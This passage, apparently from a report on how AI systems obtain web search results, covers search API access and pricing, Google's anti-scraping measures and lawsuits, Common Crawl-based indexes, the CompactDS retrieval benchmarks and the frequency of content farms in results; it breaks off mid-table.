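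Rankings can change suddenly and without explanation. In September 2026 the search consultant Glenn Gabe described a site that lost nearly all its visibility on Google and then fully recovered, around the time of a ranking update that Google had not confirmed. Schwartz (2026), in *Google More Successful In Blocking Scrapers & Tracking Tools*, reports that one commercial rank-tracking tool showed the recovery, another showed it late and a third missed it. Gabe could tell which was right only by checking the site's traffic. During such a drop, a model that relies on Google is unlikely to find the site, and its answers don't show users that anything is missing.

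Small differences in search results add up over a long task. Suppose repeating a search a week later has a 1% chance of changing a result that matters. For a task with 20 independent searches, the chance of at least one such change is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. If the chance per search is 5%, the chance for the whole task is 64%. The real effect could be larger, because an agent's later queries depend on the earlier results. A researcher who tests two models a month apart therefore can't be sure that a difference in their scores comes from the models.

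The choice of search service can change answers a great deal, although the available comparisons change other things besides the engine. For example, the large gap in Kale's tests between built-in search and the Google pipeline probably reflects poor queries as well as the engine. Switching engines also doesn't fix every problem. El Lahib and colleagues found that the date filters they tested were about equally unreliable on Google and DuckDuckGo.

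### Ways to get results and what they cost

The most direct way to use someone else's search engine is through an official API from the company that runs it. Google's Custom Search API is closed to new customers, allows existing ones at most 10,000 queries a day and shuts down on January 1, 2027. Google has another API that covers the full web, but Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that it is available only to partners under agreement.

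Other companies scrape Google's results and resell them without an agreement. Their programs load the result pages meant for people and extract the contents. SerpApi, a company in Austin, Texas, with about 42 employees, is the best known. Its founder has described using "fake browsers" that look like normal users to Google. A developer who buys from a scraper gets Google's ranking, but only as long as the scraper can get past Google's defenses.

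A third group of companies, including Brave and Exa, crawl the web and build their own indexes, so they need the cooperation of the sites they crawl but not Google's.

Some services that look like alternatives share an index. Brave points out that DuckDuckGo, a competitor, depends on Bing's, and according to the Inference Co-op's ticket, Yahoo also sends queries to Bing. A developer who adds DuckDuckGo and Yahoo as backups for Bing therefore gains little protection. A page that ranks highly on both has not passed two independent checks either.

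The table gives list prices in dollars per 1,000 searches, which do not reflect the quality of the results. SerpApi's figures come from Novaknown. The rest come from AgentMarketIndex's *Search API pricing for AI agents*, which collected them on November 26, 2026.

| Service | Price per 1,000 searches | What one search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Google Custom Search | $5, after 100 free searches a day | Up to 10 results |
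| Brave | $5 | Web results, or text selected for AI agents |
| Parallel | $5 by default, $1 in faster modes | 10 results with excerpts |
| Exa | $7 by default, $4 for the "lite" version | Up to 10 results with page text |
| Tavily | $8 for basic searches, $16 for advanced | Results with extracted page text |
| SerpApi | About $9 to $25 | Google's results |

Suppose a developer runs a million tasks and each takes 20 searches. At $5 per 1,000 searches, the cost is

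$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 20}{1{,}000} \times \$5 = \$100{,}000,$$

or ten cents per task. The same searches would cost $20,000 in Parallel's faster modes and up to $500,000 at SerpApi's highest rate. Google's official API could not do the job at any price, because 20 million searches at 10,000 a day would take almost five and a half years.

The model also has to read the search results, and AI companies charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word. If each search adds 5,000 tokens and input costs $1 per million tokens, reading the results of 20 million searches once costs another $100,000. An agent that rereads its earlier results at each step may cost several times that.

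For a small service, a search provider's terms matter more than its price. The Inference Co-op's 53 members made 4,449 searches in 30 days. Brave would charge about $17 a month for that many, after a free allowance. But chat histories contain search results, and Brave requires customers who want to store results to have a custom plan. This kind of restriction also affects researchers, who need saved results to repeat an experiment.

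### How access has narrowed

On August 11, 2025, Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs, the kind of service WebGPT had depended on. It directed customers to Grounding with Bing Search, which supplies results to AI agents on Microsoft's Azure platform. Developers have less freedom with this service than with a plain list of results that they can pass to any model.

Meanwhile, Google was making its result pages harder to scrape. In January 2025 it introduced SearchGuard, which sends a program to an unfamiliar visitor's browser to request information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser replies automatically, but most scraping programs fail the test. Scrapers found ways around it. When Google removed the setting that showed 100 results per page later that year, one company, DataForSEO, found a workaround that cut the added cost by 80%, but Google blocked the workaround within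 five days.

In August 2026 Google began replacing the links in its results with redirects that hid the destination, so a program had to follow each link to learn which page it led to. *Google forces rank trackers into 500 to 1,000 requests per query* (Rijo, 2026) reported that collecting one five-page ranking now took far more requests. By September 6 SerpApi was supplying direct addresses again, according to *SerpApi restores direct URLs after Google goto redirect rollout* (Rijo, 2026). Google had not documented the redirects or said whether they were permanent.

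A more effective round of blocking began around September 13. Derek Perkins of Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings, told Schwartz that Nozzle could collect about 80% less data than before. Sistrix, a competitor, was also collecting data more slowly. Schwartz had contacted about a dozen other companies but had not yet heard back, so the extent of the disruption was unclear. He expected the scrapers to adapt.

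Some of Google's measures also affect people. *Google Testing Sign In Protections After First Search* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a user who had to sign in before seeing any results. Rajan Patel of Google replied that this was not meant to happen on the first page but that "we may be testing something here".

Brave reported that Google's redirects had driven scrapers to its own search engine, and on November 11 it announced that it would also hide the addresses in its results. *Brave Search to encrypt result links after Google's scraping crackdown* (Lekander, 2026) describes encrypted links intended to stop bulk scraping. Developers can still buy results through Brave's API, and since November 12 an AI agent can do so without an account by paying for each search in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

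The Inference Co-op's chat service used SearXNG, a free program that sends a query to several search engines and combines the results. After Brave's change, the service attached broken citations, and some answers contained little or nothing from the pages they were supposed to draw on. When the co-op tested the alternatives on November 24, Google blocked its requests, Startpage required proof that it was human, and one tool for searching DuckDuckGo worked for about one query in five. Only Yahoo returned usable links, and the co-op did not expect that to last. These results come from one server and may partly reflect its data center's reputation, but they show that several sources can fail at once.

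### Google's case against SerpApi

Google has also tried to stop scraping through the courts. On December 19, 2025, it sued SerpApi under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It claimed that SerpApi broke the law both by getting around SearchGuard and by offering a service that does so. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised automated queries as human ones and shared the pass from one solved test with machines that had not taken it. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation. SerpApi, which reports annual revenue of a few million dollars, calculated that the minimum would total $7.06 trillion.

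Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint on July 20, 2026. The law covers only locks that protect copyrighted works. Google had described its results as information collected from the public web, often accompanied by a box that may contain copyrighted material, such as a photograph. The judge held that the law doesn't cover SearchGuard when a result page contains no copyrighted material, and she permanently dismissed this part of the case.

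For pages that contain copyrighted material, the lock must operate with the copyright owner's authority. Google has licenses to display such material but had not described any terms that authorized it to run SearchGuard on the owners' behalf. The judge allowed Google to file a new complaint on this point.

She also rejected several of SerpApi's arguments, holding that Google could sue even though it does not own the copyrights, and that the conduct Google described would count as circumvention. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint assumes that its factual claims are true, so the court has not found that SerpApi did what Google alleges.

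Google's second complaint, filed on August 10, was much narrower. Rijo (2026), in *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*, reports that it no longer covered ordinary links or the AI-generated answers on Google's result pages. To show the owners' authority, Google relied on a license from Reddit, agreements with two unnamed companies and its own privacy policy. It did not submit the agreements or quote their main terms. On November 9 the judge found all four inadequate and dismissed the complaint.

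*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that the November ruling did not declare scraping lawful. The ruling gave Google until November 30 to file a third version of its complaint, or the case would end permanently. The rulings make it difficult for Google to use this law against scraping ordinary links, but they do not require Google to give scrapers access. For developers who buy scraped results, Google's technical measures have so far threatened the supply more than its lawsuit has.

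The legal risk can also extend to customers. In October 2025 Reddit filed a similar lawsuit in New York against SerpApi, two other data companies and the AI search company Perplexity, which Novaknown lists as a SerpApi customer. Other courts do not have to follow the California judge's reasoning.

### The newspapers' suits against Brave

An independent index avoids the dispute with Google but can lead to one with publishers. On November 2, 2026, the New York Times sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. The Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News brought their own suit the same day. The newspapers allege that Brave copied their articles without permission, sold access to them to AI companies and helped readers get around paywalls (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). The claims include copyright infringement and, as in Google's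 case, circumvention of technical protections. The publishers argue that Brave's business threatens their income from subscriptions, advertising and licenses (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). The court has not yet tested these allegations.

Both suits concern Brave's index of more than 30 billion pages and the API through which it sells access. The complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere as customers. Brave advertises that developers use the API for "training and grounding" several of the largest language models. Training uses the text to build the model, while grounding supplies text for a particular answer. The three newspapers cite a Brave blog post as evidence that Anthropic used the API to train Claude 2.

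In an earlier dispute, News Corp accused Brave of misusing articles. Brave responded in March 2025 by asking a federal court in California to declare that crawling and indexing public pages for a search engine does not infringe copyright.

The publishers also complain that Brave has never disclosed its crawler's name, which makes the crawler hard to exclude. Sites list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, and well-behaved crawlers obey it. Participants in the Brave forum thread *Stop website being shown in Brave search* explain that Brave follows the rules a site sets for Google's crawler, so a site can leave Brave's index only by also leaving Google's. Brave has defended this policy on its help pages, arguing that many sites admit only Google and would shut out a smaller engine that identified itself.

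If the newspapers win, Brave may have to remove their articles or pay for them and pass on the cost. Either outcome would affect many AI products at once. A developer could lose a major news source without changing anything in its own system, much as the Inference Co-op lost its links.

### Good pages that the model cannot read

A publisher can block the search engine's crawler, which keeps the page out of the index, or block only the AI system's own fetching program. In the second case, the page still appears in the results, but the model can't open it and may have to rely on the title and a short description. The title and description of the Tech Times article on Colorado both suggested the wrong date, while the text gave the correct one. A paywall can have a similar effect by showing the model only the opening paragraphs.

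Blocks aimed at abusive programs can also shut out a search engine that a site's administrators want to admit. *Combating AI Bots*, another thread on Brave's forum, describes how this happened at the electronics site EEVblog. Its administrators made visitors from data centers pass a test to prove they were human, which greatly reduced unwanted traffic. They exempted Google, Bing and others whose network addresses they could identify. Brave's crawler was not exempt, so Brave's results began to show a "Captcha" prompt instead of the site's content. A model using Brave would therefore get the text of the test instead of the site's articles, which a model using Google could still find.

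Blocking AI systems probably makes the pages they can still reach less reliable on average. A newspaper that pays reporters and sells subscriptions has more reason to block them than a site that copies other people's articles. Suppose 60 of the 100 pages relevant to a question are reliable. If half of the reliable pages are blocked and all the others stay open, the reliable share falls from 60% to 43%. The effect varies by subject. Colorado's legislature wants people to read its laws, so its statutes should stay available even if the best reporting about them does not.

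Licenses can also determine which search engine has a page. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its content, and the agreement restricts Google from letting others extract and sell it. Smaller search companies may be unable to afford such agreements. Some try to gain sites' trust by following common rules. For example, Cloudflare's *Introducing Web Search API* (2026) describes a service with three search providers, Ceramic.ai, Exa and Linkup, that have committed to Cloudflare's standards for crawlers. Developers pay the providers' normal prices and can switch between them, which makes it easier to replace one that fails. But switching also changes the ranking, so the developer would have to test the system again.

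### Why developers use outside engines anyway

An outside engine gives a developer immediate access to an index that would take enormous work to build. Crawling an index the size of Brave's once every 30 days means fetching a billion pages a day, or more than 11,000 a second. The engine does this work before the user asks a question, so it can search billions of stored pages in a fraction of a second. The developer pays about half a cent per search.

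The large engines also have decades of experience with spam and manipulation. Google handles about 13.7 billion searches a day, and the pages people choose help it judge which results are useful. A new engine has no comparable record of users' choices. Early AI systems such as WebGPT benefited from this work without having to repeat it.

For a small organization, relying on someone else's search engine is a fairly easy choice. The Inference Co-op considered building its own index from Common Crawl and other data, which would have kept its members' queries away from other companies, but it judged this a large, long-term project and recommended Brave's API instead. A company that makes 20 million searches has more reason to consider building an index, since it could put the $100,000 it already pays for those searches toward one it controls.

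## Public crawl snapshots and self-maintained indexes

Developers can build their own search index from Common Crawl's free archive of web pages instead of crawling the whole web themselves. Gil Elbaz founded the nonprofit in 2007, and its staff of about 18 maintains more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data. AI companies have mostly used the archive to train models. A Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of it.

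### What a release contains

Common Crawl publishes a release about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a release of 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the addresses had not appeared in any earlier crawl. The release is about 7% of the size Brave reports for its own index.

The crawler collected these pages between August 7 and August 20, and the release came out on August 24, so the copies were already 4 to 17 days old. If the next release follows a month later, the oldest copies will be about seven weeks old when it appears. Averaged over that month, the stored copy of a page that changes once a week matches the live page about 6% of the time. The figure is 23% for an engine that revisits the page every 30 days and updates its index at once.

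Common Crawl acknowledges on its *News Crawl* page that a monthly schedule is poorly suited to developing events. Since 2016 it has therefore also run a smaller crawl of news sites and released the files daily. A developer who added these files would have had news stories about Colorado's new law within days, but would still have had to wait for a main release to get the legislature's own page.

Many pages are missing even from a new release. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample that generally includes only part of any website. The crawler also revisits pages less and less often if they rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). A statute that has stayed the same for years may therefore be absent from the latest release but present in an older one. A developer can merge several releases and keep the newest copy of each address. This recovers the statute,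 but it also brings back old news stories that give outdated dates for other laws.

It is hard to know how much a crawl misses, since nobody has a full list of the web's pages. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) propose a way around this in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*. Suppose each crawl captures a share $c$ of all the pages the crawler could reach, and a share $\alpha$ of addresses survives from one year to the next. The share of one crawl's addresses that turn up again in a crawl $t$ years later is then

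$$f(t) = c\,\alpha^{t}.$$

The overlap between crawls shrinks as the time between them grows. Extending the curve back to a gap of zero gives the coverage $c$. For 15 crawls of German university sites between 2013 and 2021, the method gave a coverage of 46% and a yearly survival rate of 73%, so half of the addresses disappear in about 2.2 years.

The formula assumes that each crawl is equally likely to include any page it can reach. Three Common Crawl engineers later found that this model did not fully fit either the German crawls or Common Crawl's own, and that adding a persistent core of pages improved the fit. The 46% is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies only to one country's universities.

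Other gaps are deliberate. The crawler cuts files off at 5 megabytes, up from 1 megabyte before March 2025. It also skips sites that block it in robots.txt. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the crawler is now among those that news websites block most. Common Crawl's public register of sites that have asked to be left out includes the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters, and a single entry from a US trade association covers more than 900 news sites. The missing pages are therefore often ones a developer would most want.

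### From files to a searchable index

The developer first needs plain text. Common Crawl offers the August pages as raw files, which take up about 85 terabytes compressed, and as extracted text, which takes up about 6 terabytes. The extracted text saves a lot of work, but a developer who wants more control over what happens to menus and advertisements has to process the raw files.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Programs can compare two pages by listing every sequence of, say, five words in each. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of sequences, the similarity of the pages is

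$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. A technique called MinHash estimates this figure without comparing every pair of pages in full.

Removing duplicates can delete a correction. Suppose a legislature amends a 10,000-word statute by changing only the month and day it takes effect. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.999, so they will count as duplicates under almost any threshold. If the program keeps whichever copy it processed first, the index may retain the old date. The developer can avoid this by always keeping the most recently crawled copy.

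After filtering out poor pages, the developer splits the rest into passages and runs each one through an embedding model. This model turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the query. The search then looks for the passages whose vectors $\mathbf{p}$ have the largest inner product with the query's vector $\mathbf{q}$:

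$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} q_j\,p_j.$$

An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It is likely to do well on a query like "SB 26-189", where the exact characters matter more than the meaning.

Storing the vectors is a problem at this scale. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) faced it in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, which introduces a collection called CompactDS. It has 1.9 billion passages, each with a vector of 768 numbers that take up four bytes apiece. That comes to

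$$1.9\times10^{9} \times 768 \times 4 \approx 5.8\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

or 5.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary server. The team grouped the vectors into clusters, so that a search could skip most of them, and compressed each one from 3,072 bytes to about 240. The result fits into 456 gigabytes of memory and answers a query in less than a second.

Compression makes the search less accurate, so the system first finds up to 1,000 candidates with the compressed vectors and then reranks them with a larger embedding model, whose uncompressed vectors it can keep on disk. Reranking raised the average test score from 53.8% to 55.1%. Reranking with the same embedding model as the first search did not help, so the gain came from the better model and not from undoing the compression.

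### From Sphere to CompactDS

*The Web Is Your Oyster* (Piktus, Petroni and colleagues, 2021) made an early case for searching an open collection of web pages. It presented Sphere, a collection built from CCNet, which is a cleaned and deduplicated version of Common Crawl. At the time, researchers who wanted a fixed collection usually used Wikipedia, while WebGPT, from the same year, sent its queries to Bing. Sphere was much larger and more varied than Wikipedia, and researchers could inspect its contents.

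On several tests that required outside knowledge, a system that searched Sphere matched or beat systems that searched Wikipedia, even though Sphere's pages were messier and had gaps. Sphere is larger and was harder to search. Vector search beat BM25 on Wikipedia but not on Sphere.

Four years later, CompactDS used much stricter selection. Lyu and colleagues cut the Common Crawl portion from 894 billion words to 172 billion. They then added Wikipedia, digitized books, educational texts from PDFs, mathematics pages, academic papers, code, and posts from Stack Exchange and Reddit. The final collection has 380.5 billion words from 639 million documents.

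With three passages per question and only the compressed search, all the sources together gave a higher average score (52.2%) than the best single source, mathematics (51.6%), or the Common Crawl portion (50.0%). On the one test for which the team had results from both, CompactDS did slightly better than MassiveDS, an earlier, mostly unfiltered collection that needed more than 12 terabytes of memory.

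The team then built a second system that got its pages from Google. Both systems passed their text to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "reranked" columns, the model also scored the passages for usefulness before it answered.

| Test | No search | Google | Google, reranked | CompactDS | CompactDS, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
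| MMLU, science and mathematics | 60.2 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 77.9 | 77.8 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.7 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 68.9 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, ten choices) | 39.8 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| AGI Eval (exams such as the SAT) | 56.2 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 58.9 | 59.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 55.9 | 53.0 |
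| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 29.4 | 33.7 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 32.2 | 29.5 | 29.0 | 33.3 |
| Average of the five tests | 48.3 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 55.1 | 56.0 |

CompactDS clearly leads on MMLU and MMLU Pro. Google is slightly ahead on AGI Eval, and on GPQA chemistry before reranking. GPQA has only 448 graduate-level science questions across its three subjects, so differences of a few points there mean little.

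The comparison is between two whole systems, and some of their differences favored CompactDS. Google returned ten URLs per query, and many of the pages failed to open because of errors or CAPTCHAs. The Google system also used the weaker of the two embedding models to choose its three excerpts, while CompactDS supplied ten passages ranked by the stronger one. With only the weaker model, CompactDS still averaged 53.8%, against Google's 51.3%, so the choice of embedding model explains only part of the gap.

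Test questions had also leaked onto the web, so the team deleted any paragraph in Google's pages that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. This rule was stricter than the one it applied to CompactDS. Restoring those paragraphs raised Google's MMLU Pro score from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below 53.1%.

The advantage disappeared with a stronger model. QwQ 32B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 63.1% with either source on a selection of GPQA questions, up from 58.1% without search. On 500 competition problems, it scored 94.0% with Google and 93.2% with CompactDS, a difference of four questions. Llama 3.3 70B gained an average of only 2.4 points from CompactDS, compared with 6.8 for the 8B model, and did worse on all three GPQA subjects. Today's best models have far more built-in knowledge than these, so such a collection would probably help them even less on exam questions.

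None of the tests covers recent events. CompactDS includes copies of Wikipedia from December 2018 and March 2023, and part of its web text comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot that Google processed in 2019. CompactDS contains no page about the law that Colorado's governor signed in May 2026. The scores show that a well-chosen fixed collection can replace a search engine for textbook knowledge. For questions whose answers change, a developer would have to keep rebuilding the collection, and a collection rebuilt from monthly releases would still lag weeks behind the web.

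Selecting the right passages remains a weakness, as it was for DeepMind's Gopher. For each question on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, Lyu and colleagues took 100 passages from CompactDS and gave the 8B model the three that most increased the probability of the correct answer. The model's average score rose from 63.0% to 71.2%, slightly above the 70B model without search. No real system could select passages this way, because it requires knowing the answer. Some of the chosen passages may also have led the model to the right option by chance.

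### What filters throw away

Filtering pages before they enter the index has an advantage over any later check, because the model cannot retrieve a page that the index does not contain. In *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of the index sets an upper limit on the quality of every later stage. They tested Llama 2 7B on 500 factual questions. It answered 43.2% correctly when given one correct passage, but at most 26.6% when nine irrelevant passages were added. With only irrelevant passages it answered 8.0% correctly, below the 23.6% it scored with no passages at all.

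However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Ouyang and colleagues found that irrelevant passages did little harm to newer models. Outdated passages did much more harm, and filters for spam or poor writing aren't designed to remove them.

The simplest filters use fixed rules to identify a page's language and discard pages with, for example, too many repeated lines or too few complete sentences. Other filters are classifiers, models trained on examples to score pages. For much of its web text, CompactDS used a classifier that rates educational value and kept only pages that scored at least 4 out of 5. Common Crawl now publishes quality and subject labels from IBM's GneissWeb project alongside its pages, so a developer can apply such a filter without first scoring billions of pages.

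Each of these methods also removes useful pages. Even a small error rate in language identification can ruin the results for a rare language. Suppose one page in 10,000 is in that language, and the program recognizes 95% of these pages but wrongly assigns 0.1% of all other pages to it. Among 10,000 pages, it will label about one correctly and ten incorrectly, so only 9% of the pages with that label are in the language. A developer who looks at a sample will see mostly mislabeled pages and may drop the language. English is already overrepresented in Common Crawl's data, and a filter like this would make the imbalance worse.

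Educational classifiers give higher scores to text that reads like a textbook. A forum post explaining how someone fixed an obscure fault is short and informal, so it may score badly even if no other page has the answer. Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding forums as separate sources. Adding Reddit alone raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.0%. When they removed Reddit and three other sources that had contributed little on their own, results got worse.

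Official documents have the same problem. The Colorado amendment, which gives instructions for replacing two lines of a bill, has an educational value close to zero. A law firm's clear explanation of the old law, with its June 30 deadline, would score much higher.

Any strict filter puts rare facts at risk. CompactDS kept about 19% of the words in its Common Crawl portion. If a filter keeps 19% of pages at random, a fact that appeared on $n$ pages before filtering has a $1 - 0.81^{n}$ chance of surviving on at least one. That chance is 88% for a fact on ten pages but only 19% for a fact on one. Real filters do not choose at random, so the chances for facts on a particular kind of page could be higher or lower. But the calculation shows how an index can lose most of its rare facts and still help a model do well on exams, which mainly test knowledge that appears on many pages.

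Adding provenance labels to doubtful pages is less drastic than deleting them. The developer records who published each page, when the crawler fetched it, whether it carries a cryptographic signature and how likely it is that an AI system wrote it. A search can then cover only certain publishers for a legal question but include forums for a question about a broken printer. Dai and colleagues also suggest storing the period for which each document is valid, which would let a search on May 21 exclude the superseded Colorado statute, although a person or program would still have to detect that a new law had replaced it.

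Labels for AI-written text matter more for recent pages. According to OpenWebSearch.EU, a Pew Research Center study from August 2026 found that AI had generated or processed 10% of English-language web content, and 35% of the content on sites published after 2022. A developer could avoid most of this text by using only older snapshots, but would lose everything people have written since.

### Fixed collections for testing search agents

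Fixed collections also let researchers repeat an experiment exactly, which they can't do with a live search engine. BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions from OpenAI, requires an agent to piece together facts from hard-to-find pages. Agents originally took this test on the live web, where their scores could rise because somebody had posted the answers.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) avoids these problems by replacing the live web with a fixed collection. It has 830 of the questions and 100,195 documents. Some documents contain human-verified evidence for an answer. Others are "hard negatives", which resemble the evidence but do not answer the question. Every agent searches the same documents, and researchers can check whether a wrong answer came from failing to find the evidence or from misreading it.

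They can also vary one part of the system at a time. *CAFE* (2026) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. The untrained version answered 4.4% of the questions and the best one 7.7%, a difference of about 27 questions. With a live engine, changes in the search results could easily account for a difference that small. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) uses the same collection to compare agents that query an index with agents that search the files directly with command-line tools.

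A collection of 100,195 documents is easier to search than the billions of pages on the web, and it is certain to contain the evidence for every question. *CORE* (2026) also tests its agents on a harder version using ClimbMix, an independently built web collection of about 553 million documents. A question could stay in the test only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all confirmed that ClimbMix supported every step of it.

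DeepResearchGym, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2025, applies a similar approach to deep research systems, which search for many rounds and then write a report. It provides a free search API over two fixed public web collections, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb, so a query returns the same ranking each time.

A fixed collection can't measure how well an agent deals with change. An agent that never checks dates could do well on BrowseComp-Plus and still tell a user that Colorado's law takes effect on June 30. Tests such as LiveNewsBench measure this better, but researchers can't repeat them under identical conditions, so a developer needs both kinds.

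### The Open Web Index

Few organizations can afford to build a web index alone, so a European consortium has tried to build one for everybody. The OpenWebSearch.EU project began in September 2022 with €8.5 million from the European Union and fourteen partners in seven countries, including universities, computing centers and the physics laboratory CERN. The partners launched a prototype of the Open Web Index in May 2025. The project formally ended on February 28, 2026, but most of the partners are continuing the work under a broader initiative.

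By the end of the project, the crawler had covered about 39 billion addresses in 185 languages. That is more than the 30 billion pages Brave reports, but the two figures may not count the same thing. The partners produced a 45-terabyte index from 1.25 petabytes of raw data. OpenWebSearch.EU acknowledges in *42 months in the making* that the index cannot yet compete with Google's or Bing's.

For now, companies can't use it in products. The license covers research only, because the partners consider European law on the commercial use of crawled pages too uncertain. In August 2026 they were still preparing their first search API. Researchers can download parts of the index or work with it on LUMI, a supercomputing service in Finland that offers the data ready for use. A study that the project commissioned in 2024 predicted a net benefit of about €4.5 billion over ten years from a full-scale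 index, which nobody has yet agreed to fund.

### The cost of keeping an index current

Building an index from a snapshot is mostly one-time work, but keeping it current means repeating much of that work indefinitely. Raw files from a year of monthly releases the size of August's would fill about a petabyte. New and changed pages need new vectors, and if the developer switches to a better embedding model, every passage has to be embedded again. At 1,000 passages a second, that would take 22 days for CompactDS.

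The European project's budget of €8.5 million would buy around 1.7 billion searches from a commercial API at half a cent each, ignoring the difference between euros and dollars. That budget paid for research as well as the index, and the project did not produce a commercial service. A company that makes 20 million searches a year would save little by building its own general index.

A narrow index is much cheaper. Crawling a million pages every day takes only about 12 requests a second, compared with more than 11,000 for an index the size of Brave's on a 30-day cycle. A company that answers legal questions could crawl the sites of legislatures, courts and regulators daily, use a Common Crawl release for background and buy commercial searches for everything else. Its copy of the Colorado statute would then be at most a day old, plus processing time.

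An index also exposes its owner to legal claims. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it already had. The trade body argued that copyright "is not an opt-out regime", so publishers should not have to ask for their content to be removed. In April, News/Media Alliance, another trade body, had asked Common Crawl to prohibit AI companies from using its archive. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denies that its crawler gets past paywalls.

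Removing pages is also technically difficult. Common Crawl agreed to take out the New York Times' articles, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that they were still available. Skrenta replied that the organization starts removals promptly and has never described them as instant or complete. Part of the problem is that the archive's file format does not allow changes to a file once it is written. Deleting a page from the archive also does not remove the copies that developers have already downloaded. A developer who wants to honor removal requests needs a record of which passages and vectors came from which site.

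Finally, the developer has to decide which pages belong in the index, a decision that Google or Brave would otherwise make. An index limited to official sites would give the right effective date for Colorado's law, but it might not explain which companies have to comply. Law firms and local newspapers explain this well, but many of their articles from the spring still give June 30. If the developer includes these sites, it must find and label the outdated articles and check from time to time that the sites still belong in the index.

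## Low-quality and deceptive pages in search results

Any large search index contains poor pages. Many are shallow articles published to earn advertising money. Others are designed to deceive, for example by imitating a real shop, and some are now aimed at language models that read search results rather than at people.

### How often poor pages appear

Dong and colleagues measured how common content farms, sites that publish shallow, keyword-heavy articles to attract search traffic, are in ordinary search results. They gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of 1,000 imaginary people and had it write a query that each person might type. They then collected up to ten of Google's top results for each query, which gave 8,933 sites. GPT-4.1 flagged 380 of these (4.3%) as probable content farms, mainly because of shallow content, a lack of credible sources or heavy advertising.

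If every result had an independent 4.3% chance of coming from a content farm, the chance of at least one in a list of ten would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{10} \approx 0.36.$$

But the results for a query are not independent, because content farms concentrate on subjects that bring them traffic. Suppose content farms appear only in the results for a fifth of queries, where they make up 21.5% of results. Their overall share is still 4.3%, but only 18% of all lists contain a content farm. For the affected subjects, 91% of lists contain at least one, and the average list contains two. The 36% figure is therefore probably too high for queries as a whole and much too low for some subjects.

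The 4.3% figure is uncertain, and Dong and colleagues called their use of GPT-4.1 as a judge tentative. If GPT-4.1 identified every content farm but wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary sites, the true share would be about 2.3%. If it missed half of the content farms and flagged no ordinary sites, the share would be 8.5%. The queries also came from a model rather than real users.

Content farms are only one kind of unreliable page. Dong and colleagues point out that reputable sites such as Wikipedia contain errors, and that search companies may favor sponsored content. They also describe a developer who used code from ChatGPT that came from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed his private key, and he lost about $2,500. A check for content farms would probably not have flagged GitHub, a widely used site for sharing software.

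### The quality of the pages that models cite

A model doesn't have to cite every page that a search returns. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the pages that eight language models cited in their answers to 100 questions, and compared them with Google's top five results and those of three search tools designed for AI. The questions came in equal numbers from five existing collections on shopping, factual research, fact-checking, debates and everyday queries. The study scored 3,996 sources across the 12 systems.

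Each source got a score from 1 to 5 on each of eight measures. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the team used these grades to set up a language model that scored the rest. The table shows how far, on average, the model's scores were from the students'.

| Measure | What earns a high score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The page fully answers the question | 0.56 |
| Factual accuracy | Readers can verify the claims | 0.37 |
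| Neutrality | The page doesn't push an agenda | 0.50 |
| Freshness | The page is recent or clearly maintained | 0.91 |
| Ownership | The page's owner and funding are clear | 0.54 |
| Author | A named author has credentials that readers can check | 0.44 |
| Site reputation | The site has a long record of reliability | 0.41 |
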